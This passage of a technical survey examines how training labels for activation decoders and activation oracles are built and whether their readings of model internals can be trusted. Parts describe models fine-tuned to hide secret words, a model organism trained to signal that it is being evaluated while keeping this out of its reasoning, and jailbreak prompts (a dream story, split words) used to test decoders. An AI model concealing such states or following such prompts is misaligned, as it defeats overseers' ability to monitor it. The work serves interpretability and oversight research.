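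Drawing several answers at random is another way to expose uncertainty. In the food example, ten draws would contain about four pizzas and a mixture of other foods. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models with a secret word, for which single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, which raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer came from the activation, though. If 95% of the training labels had been "pizza", nearly all the draws would agree even with an empty activation.

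### Measuring solvability

A question is solvable if the activation contains enough information to answer it. Belinkov describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between an activation and a property, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a decoder, the question has to be part of the calculation, because it may give away some of the answer. The appropriate measure is the conditional mutual information,

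I(answer; activation | question) = H(answer | question) − H(answer | activation, question)

where H is the average uncertainty that remains, measured in the same units as the loss. The result is zero if the activation adds nothing to the question. It reaches its maximum, H(answer | question), if the activation settles the answer completely.

In the food example, H(answer | question) is 1.75 nats, the loss of the best decoder. Now suppose the activation does contain one fact, whether the food is Italian. Half of the labels are Italian, and 80% of those are pizza and 20% pasta. The other half are divided equally among five foods. The overall frequencies are the same as before, but the remaining uncertainty falls to 1.05 nats. The activation therefore provides about 0.69 nats, which is exactly one bit.

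With this extra information, greedy decoding is right 50% of the time instead of 40%. When the food isn't Italian, the decoder still has to name one of five equally likely dishes because the labels always name a dish, even though the activation supports only "something not Italian". A partly solvable question can therefore also lead the decoder to invent details.

One can estimate the conditional mutual information by training one decoder with activations and another without them, then subtracting the first decoder's loss on new examples from the second's. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of both decoders. It is also an average, so a dataset with a high estimate may still contain many unsolvable questions. The labels can also be false even when the estimate is high. For example, if o1-preview always writes "superior" after the hubris instruction while Llama always replies modestly,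 the activations could predict the label perfectly even though the label is wrong about Llama.

Bauer and colleagues think that the answers in LatentQA often can't easily be retrieved from the activations, and that this may directly reward guessing. For their own dataset, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought, the reasoning that the target model writes before its answer, and asked it to cut the reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part, but plausibly answerable from the activations on that part. Replacing LatentQA with this dataset raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero means chance.

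That is a real improvement, but it's hard to attribute it to solvability alone, because the new dataset also had a newer writer and used the target model's own text. More importantly, Sonnet couldn't see the activations, so it was guessing which questions could be answered from them. Liu and colleagues similarly limited GPT-4 to questions that could be answered confidently from an image, but a person can check whether GPT-4 obeyed by looking at the image, which no one can do with activations.

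A decoder may also learn to leave out information that is present in the activation. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this by training new decoders on activations from their models with secret words. For models that gave clues but avoided the word itself, a decoder trained on the original Qwen model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for decoders trained on models with a different secret word, and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word. Probes could still recover the word from inside these decoders, so it must have been lost between that point and the answer.

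Conditional mutual information suggests a reason. If every training activation comes from a model with the same secret word, the word doesn't help predict which label goes with which activation, so training doesn't reward a decoder for reporting it. This may not be the whole explanation, since the decoders seemed to actively suppress the word in their later layers. Either way, a decoder's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

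### Is accurate reading or steering enough?

Pan and colleagues write that "because we have no ground truth for latents, our decoder may hallucinate." But they argue that a decoder that hallucinated could not have done so well on the reading tests or steered the target model successfully.

The reading tests are weaker evidence than they seem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) repeated them on attributes such as a country's currency, but also gave the input text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with no activations and no extra training. This text-only model averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder. With Ministral-8B, another open model, the text-only version scored 68% and the decoder 61%. A decoder could pass these tests by text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the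 activations and answering from its own knowledge. It would still be using information from the activations, but its correct answers wouldn't show that the target model had represented the currency.

The test with hidden personas is better evidence. Pan and colleagues used the same five user requests for every persona and gave the decoder activations only from the user's side. The words of the requests couldn't reveal whether the model was imitating Alan Turing or Marie Curie, so the decoder must have found a trace of the hidden instruction, which supports the claim that such traces are recoverable. However, the scoring was lenient enough that a decoder could invent quite a few details and still pass. The decoder answered questions about what the persona was known for, and GPT-4o then picked the best match from a list of 25 names, with instructions to look for a consensus. If GPT-4o chose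 wrongly, it tried again with answers from another conversation.

The argument also has a more basic gap, because good results on solvable questions are weak evidence of how a decoder handles unsolvable ones. Every question in these tests has a known answer, and most of the answers can be recovered from the activations or the text. A decoder could get them all right and still answer "pizza" whenever the activation was uninformative.

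Steering is stronger evidence that the decoder uses the activations. Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour they want as a question and answer, for example that the model will speak like a pirate. They calculate how to change the activations so that the decoder gives that answer a higher probability, then train a small LoRA on the target model to produce that change. If the decoder ignored the activations, changing them wouldn't affect its answer, so there would be no such change to calculate. Steering clearly changed the model's behaviour. The share of sentence pairs in which Llama preferred the stereotyped version fell from 64.3% to 60.9%, and a model steered to love the Golden Gate Bridge brought it up when asked for a recipe. Steering towards positive text barely beat prompting, scoring 2.83 against 2.80 on a five-point scale.

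These results show that the decoder has learned some connection between words and activations that also affects behaviour, but not that its answers about unmodified activations are true. If a decoder wrongly reported a pirate persona in an ordinary conversation, steering the model towards that answer might well make it talk like a pirate, but the report would still be false. The answers used for steering were also easy ones. Pan and colleagues produced them by giving the target model an explicit instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and asking the decoder 15 fixed questions about the activations of that instruction. A better test would start with the decoder's answer about an ordinary activation, remove the information behind that answer, and check whether the target model's behaviour changes.

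## Which labels can be taken from existing text?

Labels can come from existing text, without a model like o1-preview to write them. Of Karvonen and colleagues' million training examples, 600,000 have a label copied from the text around the activation, and 336,000 have a "Yes" or "No" from an already labelled dataset. The remaining 64,000 use Pan and colleagues' questions and answers.

### Predicting the words around an activation

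Context prediction is the larger of the two tasks. The target model reads a text, and the program saves the activations of one token or a few neighbouring tokens. The decoder receives those activations and must produce the words immediately before or after those tokens.

Take the sentence "Marie boiled the potatoes, drained them and mashed them with butter", and count each word or comma as one token. From the activation over "drained", the program could make either of these examples:

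| Request | Label |
|---|---|
| Predict the previous 3 tokens | "the potatoes," |
| Predict the next 4 tokens | "them and mashed them" |

The decoder doesn't receive the sentence, but it can still name the potatoes if attention has carried that information to "drained". Predicting the next words is harder, because attention only brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation over "drained" would be the same if Marie had drained the potatoes and then thrown them away. The decoder can only guess the next words from what the activation contains about potatoes and cooking.

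Half of the 600,000 examples use text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and half use LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots. Half of the examples contain a single activation, and the rest contain a run of neighbouring ones. The decoder predicts the text before the activations in half of the examples and the text after them in the other half, though the version for Claude Haiku 3.5 only predicts the text before. The label never includes any of the tokens whose activations the decoder receives, because otherwise the decoder could do well just by naming the token under each activation.

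Karvonen and colleagues give two ranges for the lengths of the activation run and the label. Both are 1 to 20 tokens long in the main text and 1 to 50 in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it describes the data in more detail and gives the same range for the classification examples. The difference affects how large a rebuilt dataset would be. If lengths are uniformly distributed, the 600,000 labels would average 25.5 tokens and total about 15 million with the appendix's range, or average 10.5 and total about 6 million with the main text's.

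The main advantage of this task is that it works with any text. Anthropic compares it to the pre-training of language models, which also learn from raw text without human labels. But much of each label is easy to guess. In "the potatoes,", only one of the three tokens has much to do with what the activation contains, and a decoder can lower its loss by learning that nouns often follow "the". Bauer and colleagues found that the loss falls very reliably as training data grows, but they warn that the decoder may only be learning such surface statistics.

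Some evidence suggests that decoders learn more than that. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested an activation oracle on text from a model's chain of thought and compared it with a language model that received the same tokens as text. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra words.

| Predicting | Decoder with activations | Language model with the same tokens |
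|---|---|---|
| The next tokens | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| The previous tokens | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The decoder's lead is three times as large for previous tokens. This makes sense because the target model had already processed those tokens and could have stored them in the activations, while the language model was given only the tokens that came after them. Some of the lead in both rows may come from the decoder's training on this task.

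### Turning labelled texts into questions

The 336,000 classification examples come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 examples from each. One of them is SST-2, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A review becomes a training example as follows:

1. The program picks the text "contains no wit, only labored gags", which SST-2 labels as negative.
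2. It decides at random whether to ask about the correct label or the other one. Here it keeps "negative".
3. It puts the label into one of about 20 differently worded questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated for this dataset. The result is "Is this a negative review?", with "Yes" as the answer. If the program had switched the label, the question would have been about a positive review and the answer would have been "No".
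4. The target model reads the review, and the program takes an activation from near the end of the text, for example from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, which is halfway through the model.
5. The decoder receives the layer number, the activation and the question, and training raises the probability of "Yes".

Step 2 keeps the answers balanced. If the program always used the correct label, every answer would be "Yes", and the decoder could reach nearly zero loss without using the activation. With equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, a decoder that doesn't use the activation has an average loss of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), unless the wording of the question reveals the answer.

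Two datasets, Geometry of Truth and SNLI, need no switching because they already contain true and false cases. Geometry of Truth consists of factual statements, and SNLI consists of pairs of sentences that may or may not be compatible. The examples below come from five of the seven datasets. The other two are SST-2 and Relations, which also tests factual knowledge.

| Dataset | Text for the target model | Question | Label | What decides the answer |
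|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | "The city of Paris is in Italy." | Is this statement true? | No | Knowledge of the world |
| SNLI | A man inspects a uniform | Is it consistent that the man is sleeping? | No | Comparing the text with the question |
| MD Gender | A note about the writer Max Landis | Is the person male? | Yes | Knowledge or clues in the text |
| NER | Protesters have marched through London | Does the text mention London? | Yes | One word in the text |
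| Tense | "They played soccer yesterday" | Is this in the present tense? | No | The form of the verb |

These tasks require quite different things of an activation. For the question about London, the activation only has to preserve one word. For the question about the sleeping man, the target model never reads the second sentence. The decoder gets that sentence in the question and has to make the comparison itself.

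The token position an activation comes from also affects what the decoder learns. Karvonen and colleagues found that always using the same position, such as the token just before the end, produced decoders that generalised poorly. They therefore pick a random position between one and five tokens from the end. However, that position can come before the words that determine the label. Suppose the target model's input is a review that ends with "but the ending is wonderful". Two tokens before the end, at "ending", the model hasn't yet processed "wonderful", so the activation may contain no verdict. The label will still be "positive", and the decoder will have to guess it.

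Two-thirds of the classification examples contain only one activation. Text inversion would be easy with the activations of a whole review. It is harder with only one, but still possible, since the activation over "gags" could preserve the words "no wit" just as well as a general sense of disapproval.

Someone has usually checked the labels in these datasets against the text, so they are probably more accurate than o1-preview's guesses about a model's behaviour. But they describe the text rather than how the target model represents it. If the target model mistakenly represented "Paris is in Italy" as true, the label would still be "No", and training would reward the decoder for giving the correct answer instead of reporting the model's mistake. This is less of a problem for film reviews, because a modern language model will seldom classify a review differently from its label.

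As with Pan and colleagues' labels, the decoder may also draw a conclusion that the target model never drew. In Anthropic's example, the target model has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish.

### Training on text through a bottleneck

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, also train on the continuation of ordinary text, but they restrict what the decoder can receive. Their target model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training works like this:

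1. The program takes a passage of 48 tokens from FineWeb and cuts it into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each.
2. The target model reads the prefix and the middle. The program collects its layer-15 activations over the middle.
3. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and gives each concept a score. It keeps the 16 highest scores and sets all others to zero.
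4. The encoder turns the remaining scores back into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
5. The decoder receives the 16 resulting vectors and predicts the suffix one token at a time. For each token, it can also use the part of the suffix that comes before it.

With W₁ and W₂ for two learned matrices and b for a learned vector, steps 3 and 4 amount to

a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b)

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If b is zero, their scores are 2 and 1. An encoder limited to one concept keeps the first, and if W₂ converts it back along the same direction, the decoder receives (2, 0). It would receive the same input if the second entry of the activation were 0 or −5. Training therefore favours concepts that preserve the information most useful for predicting the next words.

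The encoder discards information so that people can check the decoder's answers. They can read a list of 16 concepts if each has a description. An automatic procedure writes these descriptions from the passages where each concept scores highest. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit the answer.

In a joint training run of 72 million tokens, almost a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes idle concepts towards current activations, which kept more than 90% of the concepts in use.

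After this stage, the decoder can continue text but hasn't learned to answer questions. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on SynthSys, a dataset by Choi and colleagues about what a model assumes about its user. Half of the training examples are still text continuations, so that the decoder doesn't forget what it learned. Huang and colleagues train on 78 of the 80 attributes and keep gender and age for testing.

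After training on at least 36 million tokens of text, the decoder did about as well on these tests as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. It did poorly when Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active components. Training to predict web text had therefore produced an encoder whose concepts contain information about users, although that stage included no questions about users.

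Text continuation also helped decoders answer questions about the target model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues wrote prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, then asked decoders what the assistant was thinking about. Decoders trained on more text recognised the harmful request more often. The question data stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the additional text. When the prompt hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognised it 50% of the time, and every other method stayed below 30%.

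However, the dream prompt contains the harmful request in plain words, and the decoder received the activations of that prompt, so it could have succeeded by recovering the words. On prompts that split the request into three separate words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate of recognition. The bottleneck's sixteen concepts per token may be too few to keep track of words that the target model has not yet combined.

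The concepts are most interesting when the decoder gives a surprising answer. Llama's explanations for its refusals usually cite the user's safety, but the decoder's answers about 50 refusals mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the top concepts had a description that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues regard this as independent support for the decoder, but it is rather weak because the same description also includes full stops and references to future events. A concept this broad might be active on harmless requests too. Even a purely legal concept would only show that Llama had processed the legal side of the request, as we would expect when the request is to build a bomb.

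The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what else Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had already shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which supports the decoder's answers without relying on any description.

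The scores for how well the concepts' descriptions predict when the concepts are active began to level off at around 100 million tokens of text. By then, a sparse autoencoder with 50 active components was scoring higher. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting words may be too easy to force the encoder to keep learning.

### Text by other people and text by the target model

The next words in a web page are a fact about the web page. Nobody asked the target model what it expected, and it may have expected something else. Suppose that the text so far is "Marie boiled the potatoes, drained them and", and that the next word has these probabilities:

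| Next word | Among people who write such sentences | According to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| "mashed" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "served" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "added" | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that the decoder can work out both columns from the activation and its own knowledge. If it gives the target model's probabilities, its average loss on web text is

−(0.5 log 0.2 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.5) = 1.30

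If the decoder gives the writers' probabilities instead of the target model's, the loss falls to 1.03. Training on web text therefore rewards the decoder for correcting the target model's predictions, but a user would usually want to know that the model predicted "added".

The two columns will often be close, because pre-training teaches a language model to predict this sort of text. They are likely to differ more for models that have had further training, such as chatbots and models with hidden behaviours, and these are the models people most want to examine.

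Words before the activation are safer labels because the target model has already processed them. Such a label correctly describes the input, but it doesn't show what the model concluded from it. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, decoders can answer many questions by paraphrasing nearby text because they are trained mostly to predict nearby tokens.

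One way to make forward labels describe the target model is to replace the next word with the model's own probabilities for it. Huang and colleagues tried this. For each token of the suffix, they trained the decoder to minimise the difference

KL = Σ m(word) log [m(word) / d(word)]

where m is the target model's probability for a word, d is the decoder's, and the sum covers all words. The difference is zero when the decoder matches the target model exactly. In the example, a decoder that gives the writers' probabilities would score 0.27.

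They expected an improvement but got slightly worse results, with the quality of the concepts levelling off earlier. This suggests that more accurate labels may not always produce a better decoder, but the evidence is limited. They compared the two kinds of labels on only 18 million tokens of web text, where the probabilities may have been too similar for the change to matter. They also measured how interpretable the concepts were, not how truthfully the decoder answers questions.

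The other approach is to change the text. Bauer and colleagues use on-policy text, which is text generated by the target model. They argue that a decoder can predict the rest of a web page from the earlier text without learning much about the target model's computations. They accept that activations may still help with this prediction, but think web text gives the decoder a weaker signal. When the target model generated the continuation, its computations produced the words in the label. In the example, "added" would now follow half the time, and the decoder would get the lower loss of 1.03 by giving the target model's probabilities.

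On-policy text also resembles the text people want to use decoders on. Someone investigating an AI agent will collect activations while the agent is writing its own reasoning and commands. A decoder trained on web pages has learned only from activations of a model reading other people's prose. LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't solve this problem, because it dates from 2023 and its replies come from older chatbots.

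On-policy labels are also imperfect evidence of what an activation contains, because a model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and each choice affects what it writes next. If Llama happens to pick "served" after "drained them and", the following 20 words might be about a dinner party. Those words would be part of the label for the activation over "drained", even though the model hadn't yet picked "served". The first few words of a continuation are therefore better evidence than the last few. A model can also write a word without having planned it, so a correct label doesn't show that the activation contained a plan.

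Switching to on-policy text produced a small measured gain, and it isn't clear that authorship caused it. Bauer and colleagues replaced FineWeb with the target model's chains of thought, which were disproportionately about mathematics, so the new text differed in subject and style as well as authorship. They also say the original activation oracles used only pre-training text for context prediction, but half of the context-prediction data was conversations. A cleaner test would compare the target model's reasoning with another model's reasoning about the same problems.

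## Can experiments on the model supply the labels?

The sentiment of a film review and the next line of a web page are facts about text. Researchers who want facts about the target model can run an experiment on it and use the result as the label. They have tried four kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | Example question | Example label |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model answer a question and grade the answer | Will the model answer correctly? | Yes |
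| Replace an activation and run the model again | How does this change the next word? | It changes to "Italy" |
| Collect the passages that activate a certain direction | What activates this direction? | City names |
| Train a secret into the model | What is the secret word? | "Tree" |

### Grading the model's answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a model's activations can predict its mistakes. They collected their labels as follows:

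1. The target model reads a question, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?"
2. The program saves the activation of the question's last token, before the model writes anything.
3. The model answers, picking the most probable token at each step so that the result is repeatable.
4. The program compares the answer with the correct one and labels the activation "correct" or "incorrect".

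They trained linear probes on these labels. A decoder could learn from the same data if each activation were paired with the question "Will the model answer correctly?" The labels would hold for only one target model, though. A small model might give the wrong location for Hungerford while a larger one gives the right one, so anyone who switches models has to repeat the experiment.

The probe needs little more than two averages. Let μ₁ be the average activation before correct answers, μ₀ the average before incorrect ones, and μ the midpoint between them. With w = μ₁ − μ₀, the score of an activation h is

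score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

If μ₁ = (4, 1) and μ₀ = (2, 1), then w = (2, 0) and μ = (3, 1). An activation of (3.5, 6) scores 0.5, which puts it slightly on the side of the correct answers. Its second entry doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second entry.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained this probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with asking the model how confident it was and with training a classifier on the question text alone. They measured how often each method scored a question the model got right higher than one it got wrong, so guessing would give 50%. Depending on the target model, the probe beat the better alternative by 5 to 18 points on cities, 10 to 22 on birth years and 28 to 39 on simple sums. The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on new trivia questions but generalized poorly to other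 subjects. No method did well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

The grade records whether the answer was correct, which doesn't establish that the model knew in advance how it would do. The activation might only reflect how familiar the name Hungerford is, and familiar names would go with correct answers even if the model had no representation of its own chances. Some of the models reply "I don't know" without being instructed to, and these replies correlate with the probe's score, but either confidence or familiarity could explain that. A dataset should therefore ask whether the model will answer correctly, which the experiment measured, rather than whether it expects to.

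The probe may fail on word problems because the model works through them over many tokens, and the activation at the end of the question may not contain information about whether the model will make a mistake later. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest instead that activations represent correctness differently for facts and for arithmetic. The probe's large lead on simple sums is some evidence against their explanation. If the activation does lack information about later mistakes, the word problems would train a decoder to guess even though their labels are accurate.

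### Replacing an activation

A label can also record what happens when a researcher changes an activation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict such results. One of their prompts is "Paris is the capital of", which a model should continue with "France". To make a label, the program does the following:

1. It runs the target model on a matching prompt, "Rome is the capital of". It takes the activations of one token across a quarter of the layers and averages them into one vector.
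2. It runs the model on the Paris prompt and pastes this vector over the activations of the corresponding token in the same layers.
3. It records whether the most probable next word has changed, and to what.

The decoder receives the text of the Paris prompt, the pasted vector and the location where it was pasted. If the next word became "Italy", the label is that the output changes to "Italy". Li and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the replacements made no difference.

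They also trained models to predict the effect of a hint. They added a line such as "Hint: A", with a random letter, to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the target model's answer changed when they removed the line. In this task the decoder receives only text, not the target model's activations. The table shows how often each decoder correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and what it would be.

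| Decoder | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training on these labels, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, although it mattered in about half. So training on them taught the model something about itself that it couldn't report before.

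Li and colleagues see the gap between the two trained decoders as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. For the hints, a simpler explanation is that a copy of Qwen3-8B has nearly the same knowledge as Qwen3-8B, so it can work out which questions it would get right without help, while Llama has to learn Qwen's weak spots from examples. This advantage comes from being a copy and doesn't require inspecting internal states.

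For activations, the advantage may come from the decoder's vectors being similar to the target model's. Li and colleagues also trained decoders to describe what activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77.0 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a linear map to convert Llama-3.1-8B's activations into the larger model's. They too conclude that similar activations predict a good decoder. Either explanation supports starting the decoder as a copy of the target model.

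Intervention labels are correct by construction, but each describes only one replacement. The label "It changes to 'Italy'" doesn't establish what the original activation meant, and a vector taken from a prompt about Madrid might have had no effect. A label of "unchanged" is even harder to interpret. The model may have copied the information about Paris to another token before the replacement. Or the replacement may have had a large effect that the label misses. If the probability of "France" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and that of "Italy" rises to 0.4, the most probable word is still "France".

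The decoder may also need less information from the activations than the task suggests. If it can identify Rome in the pasted vector, it can get Italy from facts stored in its own weights. It then only has to learn at which positions and layers pasting a vector usually changes the output.

### Describing the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up directions called features. Some autoencoders have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*), so language models write most of the descriptions. Each feature is a vector and each description is a short text, so a finished collection is already close to a training set for a decoder.

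To describe a feature, a program finds passages that activate it strongly, and a language model looks for what they have in common. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the description might be "city names". A second language model, the simulator, can then test the description. It predicts from the description alone how active the feature will be on each token of some text. With v for the feature's direction, h(t) for the activation of token *t* and â(t) for the simulator's prediction, the score is

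score = correlation between h(t) · v and â(t)

A score of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature.

The writer never receives the vector, so the description is a pseudo-label inferred from passages. It can be too narrow if the feature is also weakly active on passages that the program didn't select. It also covers only what activates the feature. For example, a feature that is active on city names might make the model more likely to write a country's name, and the description would miss this.

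Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer what kinds of input activate a given feature, which is a direction in the model's own activations. The target answers were descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue. A language model then judged how closely the answers for 1,550 held-out features matched the catalogue's descriptions. The trained Llama model scored 76.2 out of 100. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and SelfIE, which involves no training, scored 40.1 even with five attempts per feature.

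The simulator gave a more surprising result, with descriptions from a LoRA-trained decoder scoring 45.6 and the catalogue's own descriptions scoring 43.3 (on a scale where perfect correlation is 100). Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the catalogue. A decoder can do better than its training labels when the errors are irregular. Suppose ten similar features all respond to city names, but the catalogue describes eight as "city names", one as "travel" and one as "capital letters". If the decoder can't tell from the vectors which two have the odd descriptions, its most probable answer is "city names" for all ten, which corrects two labels.

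This only works for errors that vary from label to label. If the writer always overlooks weak activations, every label has the same fault and the decoder learns it. The simulator might not detect this fault, because Li and colleagues trained it on descriptions from the same catalogue.

Pepper and colleagues, who trained only a small adapter, also found that its descriptions were sometimes more accurate than those in its training data. Although each training vector stood for a single concept, the adapter could often recover an unstated intermediate step when a model answered a question without visible reasoning. For example, to name the currency of Mozart's country of birth, the model has to identify Austria. If the adapter outputs "Austria", that is promising, but the language model reading the activation might have worked out that step itself.

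Li and colleagues' decoder improved less clearly on whole activations. Its descriptions scored 49.7 with the simulator, while SelfIE scored 43.3 with its five attempts. People who use decoders mostly want to read whole activations, so the score on held-out features may give too favourable an impression.

Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature data to their training mixture for Qwen3-8B. They trained autoencoders with 65,000 features on three layers and generated explanations for 20,000 features per layer. They tested the explanations with GPT-5 mini, and about 15,000 per layer scored above 80%. They then generated four yes-or-no questions for each of these. For a feature for scenes in sports stadiums, the questions might include "Is this feature related to stadiums?" and "Is this feature related to hospitals?"

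This produced about 180,000 questions. The explanations cost roughly $1,000, or about two cents for each one that passed. Karvonen and colleagues report mixed results that didn't justify the added complexity, and they left the data out of their final mixture. One possible reason is that a typical activation has about 80 active features, while each training vector contained only one. A decoder could learn to name isolated features without learning to pick them out of a sum.

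### Planting the answer in advance

A researcher can also train a fact into a model, and so know the answer before anyone reads an activation. Cywiński and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that play the game Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word but never states it, and the word doesn't appear in the training text either.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an activation oracle activations from prompts that don't contain the word, then asked it directly what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On models that assume the user is a certain gender and deny knowing it, the oracle was right 97% of the time, but guessing would be right half the time on that task.

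The Taboo scores depended heavily on which tokens' activations the decoder read. A decoder trained only on Pan and colleagues' data was right 4.4% of the time when it read the activations of the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when it read only those of the token that opens the assistant's turn. Planting a fact ensures that the model has learned it, but a particular activation may not contain it in a form that a decoder can read. Similarly, models trained on the invented biographies of PersonaQA could often give a fact in answer to an open question but not confirm it when asked.

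The states people want to detect often change from one prompt to the next, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a label that changes with the state. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained the model to keep the sign and any talk of testing out of its reasoning. If § appears in the final answer, the activations before it get the label "evaluation".

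When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to ordinary chatbot requests. It appeared in 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. This rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, so the sign depends on whether the model has evidence that it is being evaluated.

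But the § sign can also be missing when it should be there. In the Agentic Misalignment tests, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. The original Qwen3.5-27B's output mentioned a possible evaluation in 13.5% of those tests. The absence of § is therefore weak evidence that the model took the situation for real.

The researchers used § to test ten linear probes, 22 measures based on a method for translating activations into words, and activation oracles. None consistently did better than chance. All were built from the original model and had no training on what § meant. They may have failed to detect whatever later led the model to write §, or the activations may not yet have contained it.

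So far, researchers have mostly used planted knowledge to test decoders. It could also be used to train them, and few other labels are so certain. But a decoder trained on 20 Taboo models could learn to recognise each model instead of reading its word, as may have happened with Bersia and Gaintseva's probes, and it would then fail on the 21st. The test set would need models with new words, and preferably with secrets of another kind.

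If every training model has a secret word, "There is no secret word" is never the right answer, and a decoder questioned about an ordinary model would probably invent one. The dataset would have to include ordinary models with that answer as their label. For the section sign, nearly all the exam questions have the label "evaluation" and hardly any of the Agentic Misalignment tests do, so a decoder could learn to detect multiple-choice questions instead of the model's view of its situation.

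Planted facts may also be unusually easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this in the Taboo and gender models by making 90% of the fine-tuning data general conversation. Finally, training on these models means they can no longer serve as a held-out test. The 21% on Taboo is informative because the oracle had never trained on anything similar.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

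All of these experiments require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score a description in a way that requires no correct answer. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The two together make up a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, and the training minimises

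loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that their average is (0.5, 0.5). Each has a squared distance of 0.5 from the average. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), each has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and the FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.5 = 0.6. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstructions would give 1.

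During training, the verbaliser can write several descriptions of the same activation. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbaliser's descriptions.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started this training with plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a text up to a certain token and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. For a text about Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted, among other things, that the name needs completing as "Joseon Dynasty". These descriptions are pseudo-labels of the usual kind, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions introduce unknown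 biases.

These labels still influence the verbaliser during reinforcement learning, because a penalty keeps its choice of words close to what it was after the first stage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says this prevents descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on Claude's descriptions and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

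### Does a good reconstruction show that a description is true?

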